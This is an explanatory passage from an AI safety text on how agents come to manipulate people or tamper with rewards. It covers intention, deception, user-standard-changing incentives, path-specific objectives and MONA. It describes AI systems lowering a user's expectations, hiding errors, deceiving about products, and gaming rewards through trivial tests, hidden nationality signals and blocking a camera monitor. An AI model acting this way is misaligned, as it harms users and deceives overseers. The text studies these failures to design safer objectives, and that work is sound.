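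Carroll and colleagues quote a definition on which an action does *harm* if the person would on balance have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as better off. For example, changing the default on an organ donor form exploits people's inertia, but many consider the result beneficial. A critic could reply that bypassing people's deliberation harms them even when the result is good.

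### What an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention causally. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

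Let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of variables. In simplified form, the agent intends the values that Y takes under π if

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with Y held at its values under π),

and no smaller set of variables would satisfy this. Using a set allows for several reasons at once. Somebody may give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, when no single reason would have been enough. She intends all three results, but not the charity's newsletter, because leaving it out of Y makes no difference. The full definition also holds outcomes fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice brings them about. If a viewer falls asleep with a video running, the recommendation system gets its reward but didn't intend her to "watch" in this way.

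Under this definition, Ann's assistant can intend to change her while harming her only as a side effect. Suppose it is rewarded for her present contentment and earns 8 by talking her into expecting little. If her expectations were certain to fall just as far without the conversations, doing nothing would presumably leave her at least as content, at 9 or more, with no deduction from the assistant's reward. The assistant would then have no reason to talk to her, so it intends to lower her expectations. It does not intend to make her situation worse by her original standards, because if that loss were certain to happen anyway, doing nothing would still earn only 3 and the assistant would still talk to her.

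Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for instrumental control incentives also applies to intention. But intention concerns why the agent follows its actual policy, while the incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from separate control over a variable.

Because intention depends on the agent's own model of the world, an agent can do something terrible without intending it. In a standard philosophical example, a man on his way to murder his uncle loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Similarly, the assistant that takes every cheerful face as proof of contentment intends to make Ann content when it tells her that complaints are unwelcome. It can't intend her to hide her distress, because its model doesn't allow for hidden distress.

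Designers usually can't inspect an agent's model, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test that guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They asked the language model GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, and it told the user to call for help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user to seek help.

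The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for, or the mention of C-4 may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against safety. Telling Ann's assistant that she already expects little could likewise change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to its earlier intentions.

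*Deception* also involves a false belief. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to make somebody believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Formal work on AI builds on this definition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which one player is either strong or weak, and the opponent attacks only if that player retreats. Since the player is rarely weak, its best policy is to defend every time. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the player would honestly retreat when weak, so by defending it intends to prevent an attack. Defending while weak also keeps the opponent from learning that the player is weak. This is deception if the player intends to prevent the attack partly by making the opponent believe it is strong.

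### When incentive, intention and effect come apart

An incentive belongs to the objective, an intention to the agent, and an effect to the person. Any one of them can occur without the others:

- *An incentive alone.* The reward for contentment favours lowering Ann's expectations, but an assistant with too little training may never discover this, or may settle on a policy that is good enough.
- *An intention without the effect.* An assistant may try to lower her expectations and fail because she doesn't listen. Its intention doesn't depend on success.
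- *An effect alone.* A language model trained to imitate novels and web pages may pick up manipulative ways of talking from them, although nothing in its objective rewards it for changing anyone.

Removing the incentive to manipulate therefore won't prevent every manipulative act, and finding that incentive doesn't prove that a system has manipulated anyone. But without the incentive, improving a system's training won't encourage it to get better at manipulation.

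### What philosophers object to

In an influential account quoted by Carroll and colleagues, Daniel Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Robert Noggle's survey of the subject adds accounts based on bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and notes that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart.

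*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats this as a harm in itself, called process harm. A bad result for the person is a separate harm, called outcome harm, which may or may not follow.

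Michael Klenk gives a rival account, listed in the references of *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), in which manipulation is "sometimes hidden, always careless". He argues that a manipulator chooses whatever influence works and doesn't care whether it gives the other person good reasons. This describes many reward functions fairly well. If a reward depends only on how content Ann is, an AI earns as much for a trick as for a sound argument that pleases her equally.

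The table applies four of these ideas to Ann's case. It assumes that the assistant chose each action for the sake of its reward and that she agreed to the treatment after an honest explanation. The last column compares her situation with what it would have been if the assistant had done nothing.

| Action | Intended influence on Ann? | Hidden from her? | Bypasses her reasoning? | Worse than doing nothing? |
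|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the cause of her distress | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feed the camera a false picture | No | No influence to hide | No | No |
| Teach her to hide distress | Yes | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| Talk her into expecting little | Yes | Possibly | Depends on how | Yes by her original standards, no by her new ones |

If intended influence were enough for manipulation, treating Ann would count as manipulating her. The false picture leaves her untreated but doesn't manipulate her by any of the four tests, though it may deceive a nurse who looks at the screen. A system could therefore prevent manipulation without preventing reward tampering, or vice versa.

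The accounts disagree about whether teaching Ann to hide her distress is manipulation. If the assistant openly tells her to stop complaining and she gives in, Carroll and colleagues would call it coercion rather than manipulation, because she knows about the influence and doesn't agree to it. Someone who counts pressure as a form of manipulation would disagree. If the assistant falsely tells her that her complaints upset the nurses, it also deceives her.

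Talking her into expecting little is the hardest case because so much depends on how the assistant does it. If it claims that no treatment exists, it deceives her. It could also say nothing false but dwell on every patient whose treatment failed, much as someone could keep you off a plane by describing recent crashes. If it states its aim and argues fairly that comfort matters less than she thought, it hides nothing and respects her reasoning, but her situation drops from 3 to 2 by her original standards. This would be acceptable under the accounts based on covertness and reasoning, but not under a test based on her original standards.

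Klenk's account seems the most useful for judging a reward design because it focuses on what would change the agent's choice of how to influence someone. Its drawback is that an honest conversation could count as manipulative because the assistant would have lied if lying had worked better.

### The same numbers with different labels

In their paper on changing rewards, Carroll and colleagues argue that designers can't count on a detailed mathematical model to distinguish good influence from bad. They make the point by giving the conspiracy example a different story. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which would make her energetic.

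| Diana's state | Leave her alone | Nudge her to exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Tired | 10 | −100 |
| Energetic | −100 | 100 |

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the probabilities of moving between states. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana, because her energetic self better represents what she cares about, and that the other system should leave Bob alone. If both judgements are right, no rule that uses only the states, transitions and rewards can give the right answer in both cases, because those inputs are identical and the rule must give the same answer for both.

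An obvious objection is that the model leaves out an important difference, which is that Bob ends up believing falsehoods while Diana ends up fitter. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could ever learn everything relevant from people and include it in the rewards. People in different states may also score events on different scales, so two cases could produce the same numbers even if each person reported her evaluations accurately.

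The objection does limit the conclusion. The argument shows that somebody has to decide that false beliefs matter before the mathematics can take them into account. It doesn't show that formal models are useless for this purpose, since a richer model could include whether a change works through false beliefs. The verdict on Diana is also open to dispute, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because she may have every right to an evening on the couch.

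Ann's figures can be relabelled in the same way. Suppose she is a perfectionist who considers any day with less than ten hours of work a waste. A therapist who helps her give up that standard might leave her contentment at 9 and the value of her life by her original standards at 2, the same figures that result from talking her into accepting misery.

### When an assistant shares the person's goals

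The assistants that Emmons and colleagues study share a person's goals but can still have reasons to hide things from her, so manipulation may not require conflicting goals.

Emmons and colleagues begin with a case where the assistant has no reason to interfere with what the person observes. It installs the CUDA software on a machine whose logging is switched off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she is better off not running it and getting 0. If the assistant turns on logging, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, unlike the one Lang and colleagues described, which was trained on the evaluator's approval and learned to hide them.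 Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing the person can't observe, the two always have an optimal way of acting together in which the assistant doesn't interfere.

This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the person sees a list of ten versions of the software, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can't tell her, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. This interferes with her observations, but every optimal pair of policies requires it in this case.

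Whether this counts as manipulation depends mostly on what she knows. If she knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues generalise this by proving that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference, if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of its separate actions. If she thinks the short list is complete, the influence is hidden, though it benefits her. Letting the assistant explain itself also removes the need to interfere, but Emmons and colleagues caution that explanations take time and people may misunderstand them.

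A more troubling case arises when the assistant is trying to learn a person's preferences. With the overcooked fish, Ann's assistant only had to keep quiet, but in an example from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant shows the person something false. She is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors and only slightly prefers one. She cares much more about whether a computer is built for graphics processing, and the assistant will later have to make that choice for her. It therefore alters her screen so that one of the two appears to be a graphics machine, then watches which one she picks.

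If she believes what the screen shows, the assistant has deceived her by the usual definition, even though it did so to serve her better. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception", but their reason doesn't apply to a user who doesn't know the assistant's policy. The assistant could ask what she prefers, but they note that asking before every decision could burden her.

The assistant may also withhold information because the person it helps makes mistakes. In their example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she is more likely to choose the wrong setting when the better one is worth only 1. With the manual, she gets about 3.86 on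 average. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4, its average value, and gets about 3.93.

Offering a summary is hard to call manipulation, especially if the manual remains available, but the same reasoning can justify much more control over what a person sees. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products when she and the assistant each had information the other lacked. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for her. That comes close to coercion, which Carroll, Chan and their co-authors describe as reducing somebody's acceptable options to one. Hiding the products raises her payoff only because the payoff gives no weight to her choosing for herself.

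### Measuring manipulation

Without an agreed definition, researchers measure the parts they can observe. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of the language model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some discussed it with the model for at least five turns, while a control group read information cards. Everyone then rated their view again and could act on it, including by committing money.

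The model had a hidden goal in both chat conditions, but the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques in only one. They measured process harm by how often the model used these techniques, and estimated outcome harm from how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with the control group. The frequency of the techniques didn't consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer who measured only one kind of harm could miss the other.

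Other studies simplify the question by fixing the hidden goal in advance. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) gave a model the hidden aim of steering people towards an option the researchers had designated as harmful. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, and uses changes in belief to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can protect people. These designs work because the researchers know the goal they chose. They would not have that knowledge about an assistant that had learned to lower Ann's expectations to earn reward.

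Measuring a change in belief also doesn't show how a system caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the effects of honest arguments. If a fair argument and a misleading one each lowered Ann's expectations by 40 points, they would get the same score.

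## Objectives that ignore the agent's influence on the person

Designers who can't say which changes to a person are objectionable could stop rewarding an agent for any of them. The agent might still change her standards, but the designers would compute its reward as if it had not. Researchers have proposed several versions of this idea, which differ mainly in which standards they use in place of her changed ones.

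For Ann, a reward on present contentment is f(K, N) minus the cost of the action, and her circumstances K and her standards N both depend on what the assistant does. The alternative is f(K, N̄) minus the cost, where N̄ is a set of standards that the action can't affect. The simplest choice is N₀, the standards Ann held before the assistant acted:

| Action | Value by her original standards | Cost | Reward |
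|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the cause of her distress | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Feed the camera a false picture | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Teach her to hide distress | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Talk her into expecting little | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Treatment now earns the most, because the assistant can no longer gain 7 points by lowering Ann's standards. The figures in the table hold if the designers know her circumstances and can judge them by standards she may have given up. If they instead estimated her circumstances from her face, teaching her to hide her distress would earn 8 points again.

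### Judging the future by the current reward function

Some designs protect a reward function stored in a computer. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t is the reward function installed at time t, so it can gain by changing Θ_t. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent choosing at time k should score all future states with Θ_k, the function installed at that time. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF (reward function) optimisation*.

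Such an agent may still have an incentive to influence which function is installed later, because that function will guide its future actions. Designers can remove this incentive as they can for changes to its predictive model, by making the agent plan as if the function will stay the same.

In the 2021 version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and it resets to the intended values when the agent passes the user. A current-RF agent that takes later changes to the reward function into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. One that ignores later changes does not avoid the user or touch the tiles that hold the reward values, so its reward function resets and it collects diamonds.

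Claim 3 generalises this last result. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function and ignores later changes has no instrumental goal to influence that function. This assumes that the function is private, like the predictive model in Claims 8 and 9, and that the reward at each time depends only on the state of the world. As an example of how privacy can fail, Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

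Suppose the reward function is a file that records Ann's standards. An assistant that satisfies Claim 3 has no reason to edit the file or to stop her from revising it. But the standards in Ann's head aren't private, because they affect whether she takes her medicine and whom she calls when she is lonely. The assistant may therefore still gain by changing Ann, just as Charlie's assistant could gain by making him anxious about dehydration.

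The disadvantage of ignoring later changes is that the agent doesn't prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that carries rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, carries them out again to make room for diamonds. Ann's assistant could likewise spend a month arranging a move that it has good reason to think she will soon reject.

### The standards she would have had anyway

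Another approach lets the agent anticipate changes to its reward function without gaining from them. Stuart Armstrong and co-authors (2020) define an *uninfluenceable* reward-learning process, which Everitt and colleagues describe as one whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does.

The expert and the fool illustrate the condition. Suppose a rock is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the user. If the agent asks the expert, the reward model learns either +1 or −1, with an average of 0. If the agent asks the fool, who approves of everything, a model that treats all feedback as correct always learns +1. The average depends on whom the agent asks, so this process is influenceable, and the agent gains by visiting the fool. A direct learner that knows this about the fool keeps the average at 0 in both cases. It can still learn from the expert, because the condition fixes only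 what the agent expects before it hears the answer.

A process that tracks Ann's present wants fails the condition if the assistant can change those wants. Everitt and colleagues describe a design that can meet the condition by using a *counterfactual* reward function. The designers specify a safe policy, which the agent usually won't follow. The agent predicts which reward function would have resulted from following that policy, then maximises that function in the real world. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

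Under Claim 5, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The claim keeps the assumptions of Claim 3 and also assumes that the reward functions carry no information about how the world will change. It is weaker than Claim 3 because a motive to gather information remains. Everitt and colleagues note that Armstrong's condition has the same gap, since an agent that can't influence what it will learn may still use undesirable means to learn it sooner.

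Direct learning needs the designer to state how people's words and actions relate to what they want. A counterfactual agent can instead learn from experience how a person's feedback changes the reward function, provided that feedback has the same effect in the real and imagined worlds. But the calculation can require a lot of computing power, and the agent may ignore a real correction because the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

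For Ann, the safe policy might be to help with practical tasks and never discuss her expectations. After a week, the designers could fairly easily predict what she would have wanted under that policy. After she had lived with the AI for five years, they would need to know what she would have come to want without any conversations about her expectations, and no record could show them that.

### Clicks predicted from the original opinions

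*Agent Incentives* applies the idea to its recommendation system, which could get more clicks by changing the user's opinions. The paper proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of her original opinions predicts, instead of her actual clicks. The posts still affect her opinions, but her changed opinions don't affect the reward. The system keeps an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still has an incentive to choose posts that would have interested her originally.

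In an invented example, a user clicks on calm posts 40 per cent of the time. She clicks on angry posts 30 per cent of the time at first, but 60 per cent once she has seen one. Over ten posts, angry ones get 0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7 clicks on average and calm ones get 4, so a system rewarded for real clicks chooses the angry posts. If the system is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted from her original opinions, ten angry posts count for only 3, and it chooses the calm ones.

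The redesign works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would have clicked. If the designers trained it on people who had already seen several angry posts, it would predict about 6 clicks for the angry series, and the incentive would return in a less obvious form. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually. Even with a correct model, the redesign makes the system safer but less useful to anyone whose interests have changed.

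### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that all these designs follow one pattern. They start from *delicate* state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Their example is a person's political beliefs. It would be difficult, and perhaps wrong, to specify which beliefs a machine should encourage, so they prefer to remove any incentive for the machine to control them.

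The designers choose a default action and predict how the delicate state Z would develop after it. When the agent considers some other action a, it simulates the consequences with Z held to that prediction, while everything else responds to a as usual. Its reward is then

U(a, Z_default).

This objective is *path-specific* because it counts only effects that reach the reward along paths that avoid Z. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt prove that an agent trained on it has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

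In the main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow, so it earns a reward of only 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route, for a total reward of 10.

To apply the path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at "on the path" in every simulation. Barging and then taking the short way now scores 0, because the simulated person is still on the path afterwards. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

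To compare the agents, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also calculate a "true" score that deducts 11 for barging. The agents never see this score. They add an agent that makes a random move one time in ten, and so sometimes barges by accident:

| Agent | Ice-cream reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The clumsy agent collects more ice-cream reward than the careful one because, once the person is in the river, it starts planning from that position and takes the short way. This flexibility is often useful, but an agent designed to have no incentive to control the person's position also has no incentive to pull the person out of the water.

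In this example, designers could deduct 11 for barging, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty, and Ann's standards are one such case. A reward based on her original standards would still let the assistant gain by frightening her into healthier habits. Treating her standards as delicate prevents this. In the simulation, Ann takes her medicine and calls her friends as often as her default standards would lead her to, however anxious or obedient the assistant might make her, so the assistant gets no reward for frightening her into healthier habits or for encouraging her.

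Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to choose the default. Designers can hold the delicate state where it is now, as current-RF optimisation and the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks both do. They can assume a rule for how it changes by itself. Or they can simulate a trusted policy and use the result, as the counterfactual reward function does. Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice, but it requires a simulation of the whole system. Experiments usually can't measure the required values when there is more than one time step, because nobody can observe Ann's circumstances after treatment together with the standards she would have had without it. The designers therefore need a model of her, and the quality of the objective depends on how accurate that model is.

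### Influence without a motive

An agent can still change a person after its reason to do so is removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Twenty recommendation systems learned to predict what users would click. Satisfied users came back more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Every ten steps, copies of the best systems replaced the worst, which favoured systems that had made their users easier to predict.

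They treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since nobody objects to a service that wins loyalty by being good. Scoring the systems with preferences held at a default slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Even a system that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed people the same topics more often.

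A path-specific objective therefore makes people safe only if the delicate state is also what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hold on to them under pressure from many directions. But the content a user finds most interesting may happen to be the content that would radicalise her. One bad example can show that a system is unstable, but they know of no way to prove stability.

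The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks has the same weakness. If the user in the earlier example would originally have clicked on half of the angry posts, ten angry posts would bring a reward of 5, against 4 for ten calm ones. The system would therefore show her angry posts, which would change her opinions even though its objective ignores that effect.

### When Ann is right to change her mind

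Suppose Ann has a harmless tremor and believes it is the first sign of a fatal disease. The assistant can show her the test results and explain them, at a cost of 1. She reads them, asks her doctor, and stops believing she is dying. Her contentment rises from 3 to 8.

| Action | Reward for present contentment | Reward by her original standards |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the results | 8 − 1 = 7 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
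| Do nothing | 3 | 3 |

Her circumstances are the same, and only her beliefs, which are part of her standards, have changed. The rule gives the assistant no credit for that change, so the assistant keeps quiet. The rule treats a true explanation the same as talking her into accepting misery, because both raise her contentment through N.

If the designers keep her original preferences but correct her beliefs, the assistant earns 7 for explaining the results and 8 for staying silent. The tremor was harmless all along, so by that measure her situation is worth 8 whether or not anybody tells her. The designers could count her dread as bad in itself, but then the assistant could also earn reward by telling a patient with a fatal disease that nothing is wrong. And correcting beliefs doesn't help when a person rightly changes what she values, as a perfectionist might after therapy.

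These designs still allow the assistant to explain things. It would inform Ann if that helped bring about something else in the reward, such as her consent to treatment, and the design still counted effects produced that way. But the job of an AI tutor or therapist is to change how people think, and an objective that ignores all such changes would give it little reason to do that job.

### Five more ways to choose the standards

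In their paper on changing rewards, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose standards can change. Three judge events by the person's standards when they happen, at the end or at the start. The other five are designed to do more to prevent objectionable influence. The table describes them and shows what the system would do under each if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when it began interacting with him. Left alone, he would return to his natural state after one step.

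| Objective | What counts | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The standards he would have had at each step without the system | Shows him conspiracy theories once, then leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | His standards at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | His present standards, for the next step only | Keeps showing him conspiracy theories |
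| Privileged | One set of standards, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | All the standards he could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves him alone |

The *natural shifts* objective resembles the counterfactual reward function and avoids the worst of reward lock-in. Over ten steps, it scores only the first by Bob's present standards, which give 100 if he sees conspiracy theories. It scores the other nine by the standards of his natural state, which give 10 each if the system leaves him alone, for a total of 190. But the objective takes a person's development without the system as the standard, so it can't reward any improvement on that development. It can also still favour influence as a means, because a system serving Derek's natural ambition would push him into life as a poet, which he will hate.

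Carroll and colleagues list path-specific objectives as similar to natural shifts, but the match is only approximate because path-specific objectives also hold the person's standards fixed when predicting her behavior.

The *constrained real-time* objective deals with side effects as well as motives by ruling out any policy under which a person's cognitive states would develop differently than they would have without the system. This rule is very restrictive. Cognitive states include emotions, so relieving Ann's distress would probably break it. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

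The *myopic* objective rules out plans whose reward comes later. A system that looks one step ahead would never convert a natural Bob, who scores conversion at −100 when it happens. But the clickbait example shows that a short horizon isn't enough. Clickbait earns more reward immediately, and the penalty for disillusioning the user comes later, so a recommendation system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon would not.

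The user's disillusionment doesn't help the system earn reward here, so by the path test there is no instrumental control incentive on it. Yet every optimal short-sighted policy causes it. A short horizon also fails to protect a person if a system can change her and collect the reward within a single step. For example, if the assistant's reward is Ann's contentment straight after a conversation, it can earn that reward by persuading her during the conversation.

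A *privileged* objective uses one set of standards throughout, for example a person's standards after correction for known biases. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the standards are well chosen, but choosing them means deciding the ethical question in advance. The system may also drive the person away from the chosen standards in order to satisfy them, as in Derek's case.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of standards the person could come to have. Among such policies, they choose one that no other policy beats by one set of standards without doing worse by another. This allows influence if all the person's possible selves accept it. Often only inaction meets this condition, as with Bob, and they suggest that designers in that position ask whether to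 build the system at all.

In Ann's case, the veto can even block treatment. By her original standards, treatment is worth 5 and doing nothing 3. But a version of Ann who had learned to expect little would score her untreated circumstances at about 9 and treatment at most 10 − 3 = 7, so she would veto it. The assistant would then have to do nothing because of the standards of someone who doesn't exist and whom only objectionable persuasion would create.

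Several of these objectives also need a clear definition of inaction. That is easy to give for a recommendation system that can be switched off for a day, but much harder for an assistant that Ann lives with, because she may interpret its silence too.

### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

A method from Google DeepMind keeps the short horizon and gets its foresight from an overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim at *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through a plan whose steps work only together. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the present reward and all later ones. MONA trains the action at step i to increase only

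r_i (immediate reward) + r_i^A (approval),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

Suppose Ann's camera is secure and the assistant is rewarded each day for ten days according to the camera's reading. Each action takes effect after the first day, but its penalty is subtracted on the first day. Doing nothing earns 3 a day, for a total of 30. Treatment earns 3 − 3 = 0 on the first day and 8 on each of the other nine, for a total of 72. Teaching Ann to hide her distress earns 3 − 1 = 2 on the first day and 9 on each of the other nine, for a total of 83, so ordinary training favours it.

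Under MONA, the later readings never reach the assistant as reward. On the first day alone, doing nothing earns 3, teaching Ann to hide her distress earns 2 and treatment earns 0, so without approval the assistant would do nothing. An overseer then adds approval, predicting that treatment will make Ann better off by 5 points a day for nine days and that hiding her distress will make her worse off by 1 point a day. Treatment scores 0 + 45 = 45 and hiding her distress scores 2 − 9 = −7. The overseer doesn't have to notice that Ann's cheerful face is false, because the assistant isn't rewarded for it. But if the overseer believed that modest expectations would raise Ann's welfare from 3 to 9, talking her into expecting little would score 2 + 54 = 56, and the assistant would do that instead.

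Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an agent trained with MONA has control incentives on the present state, reward and approval, but none on later states or rewards. Under ordinary training it has incentives on all of them. An agent trained with MONA therefore still has a motive to win over its overseer, who may be Ann, for instance by making a bad step look promising.

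Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, with the same rewards in both:

- *Writing tests.* A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the task. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. MONA earned less of the measured reward but produced better code by independent tests.
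- *Loan decisions.* The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from its own rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
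- *A blocked camera.* In a small grid, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent could go on to score twice, which pays whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, and the MONA agent did not.

The loan setting shows why watching for bad behaviour may not be enough. Both versions of the model almost never triggered a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, but the monitor seems to have had little to do with this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded such mentions, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject.

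These settings are small, and the researchers designed them to contain a multi-step hack. To leave room for improvement in the programming task, they also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. The results support the argument about incentives but provide little evidence about how often such hacks arise in ordinary training.

The source of the approval was crucial. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers computed approval by passing each summary to a second model, which was no longer being trained, and checking its loan decision. The first model soon learned to signal nationality to the second. The hack returned even though the horizon was still short, because approval now depended on results.

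Farquhar and colleagues arrange the sources of approval on a scale. At the safe end, an overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. They expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the action is to an agent that will continue alone, without watching what that agent does. At the other end, she waits for the real outcome and scores the action by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between the two methods in the camera grid and built several learned approval models to begin mapping this scale.

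MONA therefore conflicts with hindsight feedback, which improved the shopping assistant by showing customers how their purchases had turned out. Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback given in advance will be safer for very capable systems, because an agent can arrange the outcomes people later judge it on. But the two methods address different failures. The shopping assistant made false claims within a single conversation, which MONA does not prevent. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with other methods for single steps, and choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge. If the assistant can persuade Ann to expect little within one conversation, a whole conversation is too large a step for an overseer who sees only the result.

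An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that no overseer would have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues think such an agent would have had great difficulty finding AlphaGo's 37th move, which looked like a mistake to expert players. For that reason they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose errors people could usually still detect. Ann's assistant would likewise miss the best treatment for her if her doctors didn't expect it to work.
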